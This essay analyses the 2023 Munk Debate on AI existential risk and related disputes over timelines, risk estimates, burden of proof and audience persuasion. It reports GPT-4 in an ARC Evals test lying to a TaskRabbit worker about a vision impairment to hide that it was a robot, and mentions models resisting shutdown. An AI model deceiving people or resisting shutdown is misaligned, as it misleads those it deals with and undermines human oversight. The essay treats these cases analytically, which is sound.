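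Her main concern now is measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to test it. She recommends methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, and recalls Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's faces and posture for a sign to stop tapping its hoof. This is a serious warning about benchmarks, where a model may succeed through a shortcut that won't exist in real life. The warning applies less to a proof, which is valid however the machine found it, or to a successful break-in.

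Expert forecasts have fluctuated more than AI progress has. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a wave of short forecasts after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025. Doubts followed later in 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Throughout this period AI got "a bit more useful every month". Someone who had kept to Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years would never have had reason to abandon it.

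### Whether the date mattered

Byrnes thought that the debaters in Toronto spent too much time on dates. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, he wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. The motion, as given in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), refers only to "AI research and development" and doesn't specify a year or a kind of AI. Byrnes agreed with the skeptics that language models were a dead end, but he was still worried because other researchers were working on everything that the skeptics said was missing. He was also unhappy with Bengio, who was on his own side, because he thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the danger matters only if superhuman AI is less than twenty years away.

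This is a good objection to arguing against the motion from the faults of language models. It applies especially to LeCun, who expected to reach human-level AI by another route. Mitchell could answer that she saw no route at all. But Byrnes replied that nobody should be 99% sure whether a research field is more or less than thirty years from some goal. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure specialty. People routinely plan that far ahead when they save for retirement or build a railway.

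The meteor comparison is imperfect because astronomers would know what was coming and could start designing something to deflect it. If AI is where turbojets were in 1930, as LeCun thought, early safety research may be wasted. Turner's regrets about his power-seeking theorems lend this some support. But in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by safety, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. A version of that method later turned raw language models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT.

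The case for starting AI safety research early depends on how much of the work will still apply to the machine that somebody eventually builds. Suppose superhuman AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 20 years from now, and that making it safe takes ten years of research. Starting today gives researchers a 67% chance of finishing in time, and starting in five years gives them 33%. But if everything they learn in the first five years turns out to be useless, their chance is 33% either way. Bengio had another reason not to wait, which applies whatever the design. He expected governments to be as slow about AI as they have been about climate change.

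## How much evidence the warning needed

Safety research and restrictions on AI cost money and delay benefits, so the debaters also had to decide how probable a catastrophe must be to justify them. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people can fix the value alignment problem, while Russell was unwilling to take such a risk with humanity's existence. If so, the two sides could have disagreed about what to do even if they agreed on the odds.

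If failure meant extinction, the other 0.1% would amount to almost 8 million expected deaths. The turbojet, LeCun's later example, has to meet a much higher standard. Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if each had a 99.9% chance of landing safely, about a hundred would crash daily.

LeCun replied to other parts of Bengio's summary but neither accepted nor rejected the 99.9% figure. He later suggested that he and Russell disagreed about how likely an accidental catastrophe was. Judging by the figures from 2023, he seems to have identified the disagreement better than Bengio had.

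### The asteroid comparison

In Toronto, LeCun compared the risk from AI to the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, according to von Wendt's comments under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Von Wendt's table gives Tegmark's estimate for AI as above 10%. Mitchell declined to name a number. Von Wendt gives no time span for these figures and is their only source, since Video Highlight's summary of the film does not mention an asteroid.

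The time span makes a large difference to the comparison, which Byrnes discussed under his own post on the debate, *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023). He cited Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century. That is 1 in 100 million per year, so Tegmark was probably quoting an annual figure, whereas his 10% is very unlikely to have been annual. Over a century, his two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000, compared with 10 million for the raw numbers.

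| Person | Estimate | Of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | About the same as for an asteroid | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not given |
| Mitchell | No number; "negligible" in von Wendt's table | The same | Foreseeable future |
| Tegmark | Above 10% | The same | Not given |
| Von Wendt | Above 1% | The same | Not given |
| Byrnes | Above 50%, if forced to pick a number | Human extinction from AI | 30 years |
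| Hanson | Under 1% | Doom from AI | Not given |
| Shapira | About 50% | The same | Not given |

Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk because they have counted craters and tracked nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth. LeCun had no comparable record for AI, only a belief about how engineers behave, which may be right but cannot support a probability as low as one in a million. Tegmark had no such record for his 10% either, though it takes less evidence to justify being very uncertain than being almost sure.

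Part of the gap may also come from the men estimating different things. Byrnes compared the debaters to people discussing whether fire can spread through a city. An outsider sees that it rarely does, whereas the fire chief regards it as a serious danger because preventing it is his job. LeCun called the risk negligible partly because he expected engineers to deal with it. Byrnes parodied this view by saying that everybody could die by jumping off a cliff at the same moment, yet nobody needs laws or research to prevent that. Bengio thought AI did need laws and research. Two people could therefore give very different probabilities while agreeing about what would happen if nobody took precautions.

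### Killer gerbils

Pinker objected to the argument that if extinction is infinitely bad, even a minute chance of it outweighs every ordinary problem, because a tiny number multiplied by infinity is still infinite. He argued that the same reasoning would justify preparing for any danger, even an attack by killer gerbils.

The usual reply is that proponents claim a substantial probability, so they don't need infinite stakes. The table below shows when this reply works. Suppose a program costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of a danger that, without the program, has the listed probability of killing all 8 billion people alive. The figure for the gerbils is invented. The last column also counts future people, using Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could support at least 10^16 more human lives.

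| Danger | Probability | Cost per life saved, people alive now | Cost per life saved, future people included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, at Tegmark's lower limit | 1 in 10 | $125 | A hundredth of a cent |
| AI, if it is like an asteroid | 1 in a million | $12.5 million | $10 |
| Killer gerbils | 1 in a trillion | $12.5 trillion | $10 million |

The US Department of Transportation considers it worth spending about $13 million to prevent one death. By that standard, and counting only people now alive, the program is a bargain at Tegmark's probability, barely worthwhile at LeCun's, and absurdly expensive against gerbils. If future people count too, it is worth the money in all three cases. Pinker's objection therefore works against anyone who starts from a tiny probability and relies on the number of future people. It does not affect Tegmark's argument if his 10% is roughly right, because the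 program would then save lives at $12,500 each even if it removed only a thousandth of the danger.

Some proponents agreed with Pinker that a small enough risk can be ignored. Von Wendt wrote that there would be no reason to worry if the risk really were 1 in 100 million, and Byrnes said the same of a "1-in-a-gazillion chance". But a commenter under Byrnes's post calculated that a 0.0001% chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and concluded that anyone offering reassurance has a much higher burden of proof. Another commenter had already objected that this kind of reasoning comes close to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening an absurdly large harm that nobody can rule out.

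Tegmark's argument on stage was open to the same objection. The blog post *Munk Debate on AI* (2025) quotes him saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." This is easier to defend than a 10% risk, but it is also true of things that pose no serious threat.

### Who had to prove what

Mitchell argued in her opening statement that people should assess threats from AI on scientific evidence, and that the fear of extinction rested on unfounded speculation. She compared calls to halt AI research with calls to restrict vaccines because of imagined dangers, since both could deprive people of real benefits. In his rebuttal, Tegmark asked instead for extraordinary evidence that AI was not a threat. He had complained to Griffiths, in the interviews that The Hub transcribed, about people who admit they have no idea how soon superhuman AI will come yet are sure it is far away. One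 of von Wendt's readers thought Tegmark was simply reversing the burden of proof.

A proponent speaking in Toronto also made a medical comparison, pointing out that companies must show a new medicine is safe before they can sell it, and wanted the same rule for powerful AI. This fits Mitchell's vaccine example rather well. Fears about approved vaccines are usually unfounded because the manufacturers first had to test them on thousands of volunteers, and nobody had tested superhuman AI. But while a trial can measure how often a medicine harms patients, no trial can show that a future machine will never cause a catastrophe, so a strict burden of proof on developers could be as impossible to meet as the one Mitchell placed on her opponents.

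Bengio apparently brought up the teapot that the philosopher Bertrand Russell imagined orbiting the sun. Russell argued that anyone who believes in the teapot has to supply the evidence, and that nobody has to disprove it. Bengio answered that there is no evidence for a teapot, but plenty that machines are becoming more intelligent. This is a good reply to the charge that superhuman AI is pure invention, but it supports only the first half of his case, because machines could become more intelligent without escaping control.

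Byrnes made the most direct attack on the demand for a validated model. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer to Earth each year. Everyone would agree that the aliens might wipe people out, yet nobody could calculate the probability with a mathematical model tested against data. He considered one possible model, based on how often species on Earth have driven other species extinct, and doubted that it would apply to visitors from space. He argued that skeptics who did accept this model should also accept it for AI, because advanced AI will have much in common with a new intelligent species.

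Mitchell would probably answer that everybody can see the fleet in Byrnes's example. In Toronto, one speaker compared the debate to a boat trip on which Bengio worries about a waterfall ahead and Mitchell asks whether there is a waterfall at all. Her side also pointed out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines. Byrnes needed his example to show only that a worry can be reasonable without a tested model, and it does. It does not establish that AI research resembles the fleet, so his opponents could fairly ask him for evidence equivalent to the telescope images.

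Tim Scarfe and David Foster asked for something similar in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, complaining that Tegmark had offered no credible mechanism by which AI would lead to extinction. A detailed mechanism would give critics something to test, but it would also be less probable than the general claim, because each added detail could turn out differently. Refuting one scenario also would not refute the others.

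Sometimes scientists can meet Mitchell's standard. Griffiths asked LeCun about the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They knew enough about the nuclear reactions involved to calculate, before the first test, that it would not. A commenter under Byrnes's post said that for a meteor, several space agencies would announce a probability and publish their calculations. Astronomers did much the same in early 2025, when the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3% and then, after more observations, fell almost to zero. The commenter noted that AI has no comparable set of independent groups. AI also has nothing like the law of gravity, which all the agencies use.

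Evidence about AI is therefore likely to be indirect. Proponents can point to models that resist correction or deceive people in ordinary use, especially if better models do it more often. Skeptics can point to safeguards that keep working as models improve, and to warnings that proved wrong when somebody checked them. But people who start with very different estimates of the danger can agree about such evidence and still disagree widely about the danger. An experimental result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise a 10% estimate to 53%, but would raise an estimate of 1 in 100 million only to about 1 in 10 million. Someone who started at the lower estimate would need seven such independent results to reach 9%.

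### The CAPTCHA story

One piece of indirect evidence became famous in March 2023. Cox's *GPT-4 hired unwitting TaskRabbit worker* and other press articles reported that GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it, and had falsely denied being a robot.

ARC Evals, now METR, later published a record of its test, *The TaskRabbit example*, which largely supports Mitchell's complaint that people had done much of the work. The testers told GPT-4 in its instructions that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and wanted an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Its task was to hire a human to open the account. The testers supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the results to it in text.

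The worker opened the account without asking awkward questions. GPT-4 then tried to log in, ran into another CAPTCHA, and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted that idea and wrote in a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. After solving one, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. By the time it tried to use the worker's next answer, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

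ARC Evals explained that it had let people help the model to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach, and that it stopped doing so in later tests. Mitchell's correction removed much of the story's value as evidence that AI could act independently, but nobody had told the model to lie. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that builds on her analysis, goes slightly too far in saying that the lie emerged only after the staff directed GPT-4 to log in to the new account. In the published record, the model decides by itself to check that the account works. The episode is still a small but real example of a model deceiving someone because the truth would have interfered with its task.

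### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Mitchell also argued, in her opening and closing statements, that discussing extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as disinformation and bias. Zador had made an early version of this argument in the Facebook thread. He expected AI to have profound and partly bad effects on society, as social media had, and thought "killer robots" distracted from those more serious issues. He conceded that the robots might be a metaphor for everything frightening about the technology.

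Byrnes gave three replies to the argument that talk of extinction risk distracts from present problems. First, the same reasoning applies to any two problems, so climate change would distract from obesity. Second, the present and future problems overlap, since engineers' inability to see why a large model behaves as it does makes both worse. Third, the argument assumes that the motion is false, because a 10% chance of extinction would deserve attention even if other serious problems lost some of it.

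One of his readers objected to the first reply, arguing that public attention is limited and that a government that spent billions to rescue one man from Mars would be neglecting better causes. Byrnes agreed that people have to choose, but said that the choice depends on whether the risk is closer to 10% or to nothing. That seems right, and it means that the distraction argument adds little by itself, since people who already think the risk is negligible don't need it and others have no reason to accept it. Byrnes also suspected that the argument was partly about status, because a cause that gains prominence raises the standing of the people associated with it at the expense of others.

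Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this distraction happens in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

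This is good evidence against the claim that individuals have a fixed supply of worry about AI. It doesn't settle what happens to more obviously limited resources, such as research grants, newspaper space or a legislature's time. Erich Grunewald looked at some of these in December 2023, including policy, web searches and the online following of people who campaign about present harms. He found no sign that interest in present harms had fallen as talk of extinction grew. His comparison can't rule out that interest would have grown even more without that talk.

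### Catastrophe short of extinction

The Munk motion poorly represented the views of people who feared a terrible but survivable outcome. Someone at the Toronto debate remarked that killing one percent of humanity would be a catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. One percent is about 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Yudkowsky, Marcus and Aaronson discussed this possibility at greater length in the 2023 roundtable on the podcast Conversations with Coleman.

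Yudkowsky opened with the case for extinction. He said that engineers grow AI systems more than they build them and cannot interpret the enormous tables of numbers that result. If they keep going, he argued, they will produce something smarter than humanity whose preferences they cannot shape, and people will probably die because it will use their resources for something else. For example, it might build so many power plants that the Earth's surface becomes too hot to live on.

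Marcus agreed that machines would eventually become smarter than people, perhaps in ten years and perhaps in a thousand. He did not accept that they would by default want something fatal to humanity, or that they would be able to achieve it. He argued that killing every human would be difficult because some people are in Antarctica and others would respond differently to a given pathogen. This is a reasonable argument about a plague, but it does not address Yudkowsky's scenario of an overheated planet or an enemy that searched for survivors.

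Marcus expected "mayhem" from systems that do almost, but not exactly, what people asked for. He thought the danger depended on how much power people give a machine as well as on how intelligent it is, and he found it disconcerting that programs built on GPT-4 could already use the internet and run code. He called the present a dress rehearsal. Microsoft had kept its chatbot Sydney running in early 2023 after it behaved very strangely, and he concluded that companies can decide such things as they like. He therefore wanted governments to start drafting international treaties before they needed them.

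Aaronson was more agnostic. He said that twenty years earlier he would have got a lot wrong about the AI of 2023, and that he could imagine a future AI replacing humanity, keeping people as pets or being a much better ChatGPT. He preferred to work on nearer harms because researchers can see whether their solutions work, and may learn something useful for the larger problem. This is a better argument for studying present harms than the claim that extinction is a distraction, because it does not dismiss the larger danger. Yudkowsky doubted that this approach would work, because he thought researchers were heading into the big problems with "a bunch of little solutions that aren't going to scale".

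The three disagreed most about what to do. Yudkowsky said that if AI were guaranteed to do no more harm than social media, people should enjoy the benefits. Because he expected far worse, he wanted an international moratorium on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and he wanted the necessary chips confined to monitored data centers. He said countries would have to be ready to destroy an illegal data center with conventional weapons. Aaronson said he was not ready for that, though he could imagine a threat imminent enough to change his mind, and he worried about causing one catastrophe while trying to prevent another. Marcus also thought it was far too early to bomb data centers.

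Their middle position needs less evidence than Yudkowsky's because a catastrophe that leaves survivors requires fewer things to go wrong than extinction does, and drafting a treaty is much less drastic than enforcing one by air strike. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still support most of what Marcus proposed.

### Bengio's later replies

In July 2024, Bengio returned to the skeptics' arguments in an essay on the reasons people give for not taking AI safety seriously. He addressed readers who believe that human-level AI is impossible or many decades away, those who expect a superintelligence to be kind, and those who trust companies and existing laws to keep AI safe. Together, these views include much of what Mitchell and LeCun had defended in Toronto. He also addressed LeCun's case for releasing powerful AI openly.

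He answered the objection about distraction by arguing that society has to deal with present harms and catastrophic risks together. He also rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, which holds that an infinite stake outweighs any doubt. He wrote that the probabilities are not tiny, much as other proponents had told Pinker, and cited surveys of AI researchers as evidence. Surveys are better than relying on one's own guess, but the researchers had no tested model either.

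In the essay, Bengio argued that nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its developers intend, and that people should take precautions until somebody does. Mitchell could accept the first claim and still ask why anyone needs precautions now against a machine she does not expect in the foreseeable future. Bengio did not give her the model she wanted, and he said little about LeCun's objective-driven design or LeCun's claim that a specialized protective machine would always beat a general one.

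## Whether the debates changed anyone's mind

Bengio wrote his 2024 essay a year after he and Tegmark officially lost the Munk Debate. Before the debate began, 67% of the Toronto audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said the debate could change their minds, which Griffiths called extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

| Vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
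| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, as first reported | 61% | 39% |
| After, final count | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates awards the win to the side that gains votes. It therefore lists a swing of −3% and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although nearly two thirds of the final votes still backed the motion. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a Toronto blogger's report from the following week, puts the gain at 4%. Rounding probably explains the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is almost four points.

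### How far to trust the vote

According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system apparently broke down at the end of the evening, and the organisers had to ask people for their votes by email. They do not seem to have published how many replied, and without that number it is impossible to tell whether a three-point change is meaningful.

If 500 people replied and they were a random sample of the audience, the standard error (how far a sample's percentage typically differs from the true one by chance) would be the square root of 0.64 × 0.36 / 500, or about 2 percentage points. The official swing is only about one and a half times the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

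More replies would shrink this error, but they would not fix the problem of who chose to reply. If nobody in the hall had changed their mind, but 25% of the motion's supporters and 28.5% of its opponents had answered the email, the result would have been the published 64% to 36%. That small difference in response rates would have been enough to make the skeptics the winners.

As a rough check, von Wendt used the film to count raised hands among the people sitting behind the stage and got almost a tie. Griffiths's remarks suggest that he couldn't see a clear majority in the hall either. If the people behind the stage were typical, the audience moved further toward the skeptics than the final count suggests, but they were only a small part of the audience.

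Munk Debates had announced a wrong result before. In November 2018 Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, debated the writer David Frum on whether the future of Western politics was populist. The organisers announced that support for Bannon's side had jumped from 28% to 57%. They then apologised and said support had stayed at 28%.

Munk Debates (2023) misread its own figures when it wrote, six days after the AI debate, that only 3 percent of the audience "changed their opinions". Three percentage points was the net change in support. Among a thousand voters, support falls from 670 to 640 if 30 people go over to the skeptics, but also if 330 go over and 300 come the other way. The totals don't show which of these is closer to what happened, so they can't be used to check whether the 92% who called themselves persuadable were right.

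The rule for choosing a winner also handicaps whichever side starts ahead. If one person in ten on each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, because the proponents started with twice as many supporters. The official result matches this, as one would expect if the two teams were equally persuasive.

### Why observers thought the skeptics gained

Von Wendt had expected an easy win for Bengio and Tegmark, and wrote his explanations of the result when it was still reported as 61% to 39%. He suspected that the skeptics benefited from disagreeing with each other. Mitchell dismissed the danger altogether, which made LeCun look moderate, and undecided listeners may have settled on his position as the middle ground. Von Wendt called this highly speculative, but suggested that Bengio might have done better beside someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky.

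Von Wendt also thought the skeptics' arguments were easier to follow, because everybody knows that people have feared new technologies before and that the press exaggerates, while few people arrive at a debate knowing why a machine might protect itself in order to fetch coffee. One of his readers instead blamed missed chances, such as the failure to tell Mitchell that a superintelligence might understand what people want and not care. Von Wendt thought Mitchell's dismissiveness probably damaged her reputation, whereas the reader thought an average audience would take it for confidence.

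The proponents attributed the loss to presentation. A more skeptical reader had a simpler explanation, that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, including that AI will probably help people deal with other existential risks. This reader also thought Tegmark had relied on appeals to authority. None of them had evidence from the people who had switched sides, and a swing this small may not need an explanation.

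The skeptical reader moved toward Bengio after watching, mostly because the skeptics made only points the reader already knew and agreed with. None of these theories predicts that shift. If this is common, a good argument has little effect on people who already know and agree with it, and a debate's effect depends on what the audience has heard before.

### The same people before and after

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is based on answers from the same people before and after the event, data the Toronto organisers lacked. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then spent about 35 minutes asking Soares to explain his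 case and putting counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

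| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People arrived with similar estimates whether or not they knew the arguments, so newcomers did not shift more simply because they had more room to move. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. The experts' 20% is only two people, too few to show that experts become less worried, but the event fairly clearly moved newcomers more than people who already knew the arguments.

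The upward direction is less informative. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk on an audience that had chosen to hear it, and Kestin was there to question him, not to argue the opposing case. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares surveyed people immediately afterward, so they could not tell how many still held their new opinion a month later.

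### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023, just before the Munk Debate, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a slower format than a stage debate, which gives people a couple of hours and rewards them for winning. It paired two groups in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute released the results in March 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version.

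Each group had eleven members. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, and two were experts in the field. The concerned group were all experts, and the institute found them through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

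They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a term the institute defined more narrowly than Bengio had in Toronto. It covered only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which humanity prospered but had lost control of its future to machines would not count.

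| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small movement had little to do with the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not misunderstood each other. This counts against the hope that the Toronto debaters would have converged with more time and a better format.

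The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the year 2100. Most of these answers were due by 2030. The institute gives an example of a fairly good crux for each side, and in each example the participant thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening.

| Participant | Estimate now | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
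| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

In each row, the weighted average of the two later estimates, with weights of 20% and 80%, equals the present estimate. It must, because anyone who expects on balance to become more worried should be more worried already. The same logic limits how much a crux can narrow a disagreement, since two sides who both expected a question to bring them together would already be closer.

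One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Skeptics said they would take a real demonstration much more seriously than a theoretical argument. Later tests in which models resisted shutdown provided some of what they asked for, but did little to show that a model could survive on its own.

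The two groups agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The groups differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

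They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. Much of the Munk Debate looks like a short version of this dispute, with Mitchell asking for evidence and Tegmark asking what usually happens to the less intelligent species.

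"Skeptic" was a relative term. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability and still support the same policy.

Twenty-two people are a small sample, and another eleven concerned experts might have argued differently. The superforecasters' general record may also be a poor guide to AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in the institute's earlier tournament gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI then achieved. The experts in that tournament also underestimated AI. This is a reason to distrust a date like 2450, but it is weaker evidence about whether a very capable machine would kill anyone.

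One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thought the more likely explanation was that people would take a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign of surprising new evidence, rather than that they would conform.

### Whether skeptics know the arguments

If informed people barely changed their minds, perhaps most skeptics are uninformed. Field (2025) argues for a version of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mainly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 experts took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

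Only 21% of respondents in Field's survey said they knew instrumental convergence "well" or "a fair amount". Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field writes more loosely in the abstract that 21% had heard of it. LeCun and Russell argued about the concept in 2019, when most of their colleagues apparently couldn't have explained it.

Among respondents who knew the concept, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew that term thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

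The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried is rather thin. In Field's study, the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI risk fellowship that also supported the study. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so this small group may have produced a good part of the correlation. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

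Field tested whether reading changes people's minds. He randomly assigned respondents one of four passages, including one by Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little for him to rule out chance. A short passage is a weak intervention, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

People can also reach the conclusion without knowing the term for it. Most respondents did not know the term, but 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% considered those risks overstated. The response rate was about 10%, so these percentages may not represent the field, since researchers who find the subject silly had little reason to take the survey.

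Field's explanation does not fit the debaters well. LeCun and Mitchell remained unpersuaded, even though LeCun had read Russell's argument closely enough to propose a safeguard against the risk it describes, and Mitchell had written about alignment for a general audience.

### What the debaters changed their minds about

Bengio's views changed the most between 2019 and 2023, and he credited ChatGPT and GPT-4 rather than a debate. In a comment on von Wendt's post, he explained that he had been reading a few AI safety papers for about a decade but had only recently begun to write about the subject. He was therefore familiar with Russell's argument long before he treated it as urgent.

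Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind for much the same reason, according to LeCun in the interviews transcribed by The Hub. LeCun said Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" a few months earlier, when he realised that human-level AI might be about 20 years away instead of 50 or 100, and only then began to think about the consequences.

LeCun had seen the same models and did not change his position, which was consistent with his reasons for holding it. He was confident mainly because he expected engineers to keep machines under control, and he already expected human-level AI eventually, so an earlier arrival gave him less reason to worry than it gave Bengio. Mitchell's case depended much more on human-level AI being far off. She has since become a little less definite about what language models lack, though she has not changed sides.

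LeCun's expectations about timing may have moved in the opposite direction from Bengio's. Tegmark told Griffiths in 2023 that he thought LeCun had shortened his timelines a bit. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when LeCun was asked about superintelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026) reports that he also called expectations of human-level AI "overblown". He was 65, so he need not have meant a very long time, and superintelligence is a higher bar than the human-level AI he had discussed in 2023.

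Before the Toronto debate, Griffiths invited the speakers to name the opposing argument they found most credible. LeCun chose the difficulty of designing safe AI and Mitchell chose malicious users, but neither thought their chosen argument was strong enough to support the motion. Tegmark named no argument, but said he had become more hopeful because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. Three of the concerned forecasters gave a similar reason for lowering their estimates that spring.

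LeCun and Bengio were still arguing in public in 2026, by then over whether AI should have goals. LeCun's objective-driven AI depends on a goal, while Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to have none.
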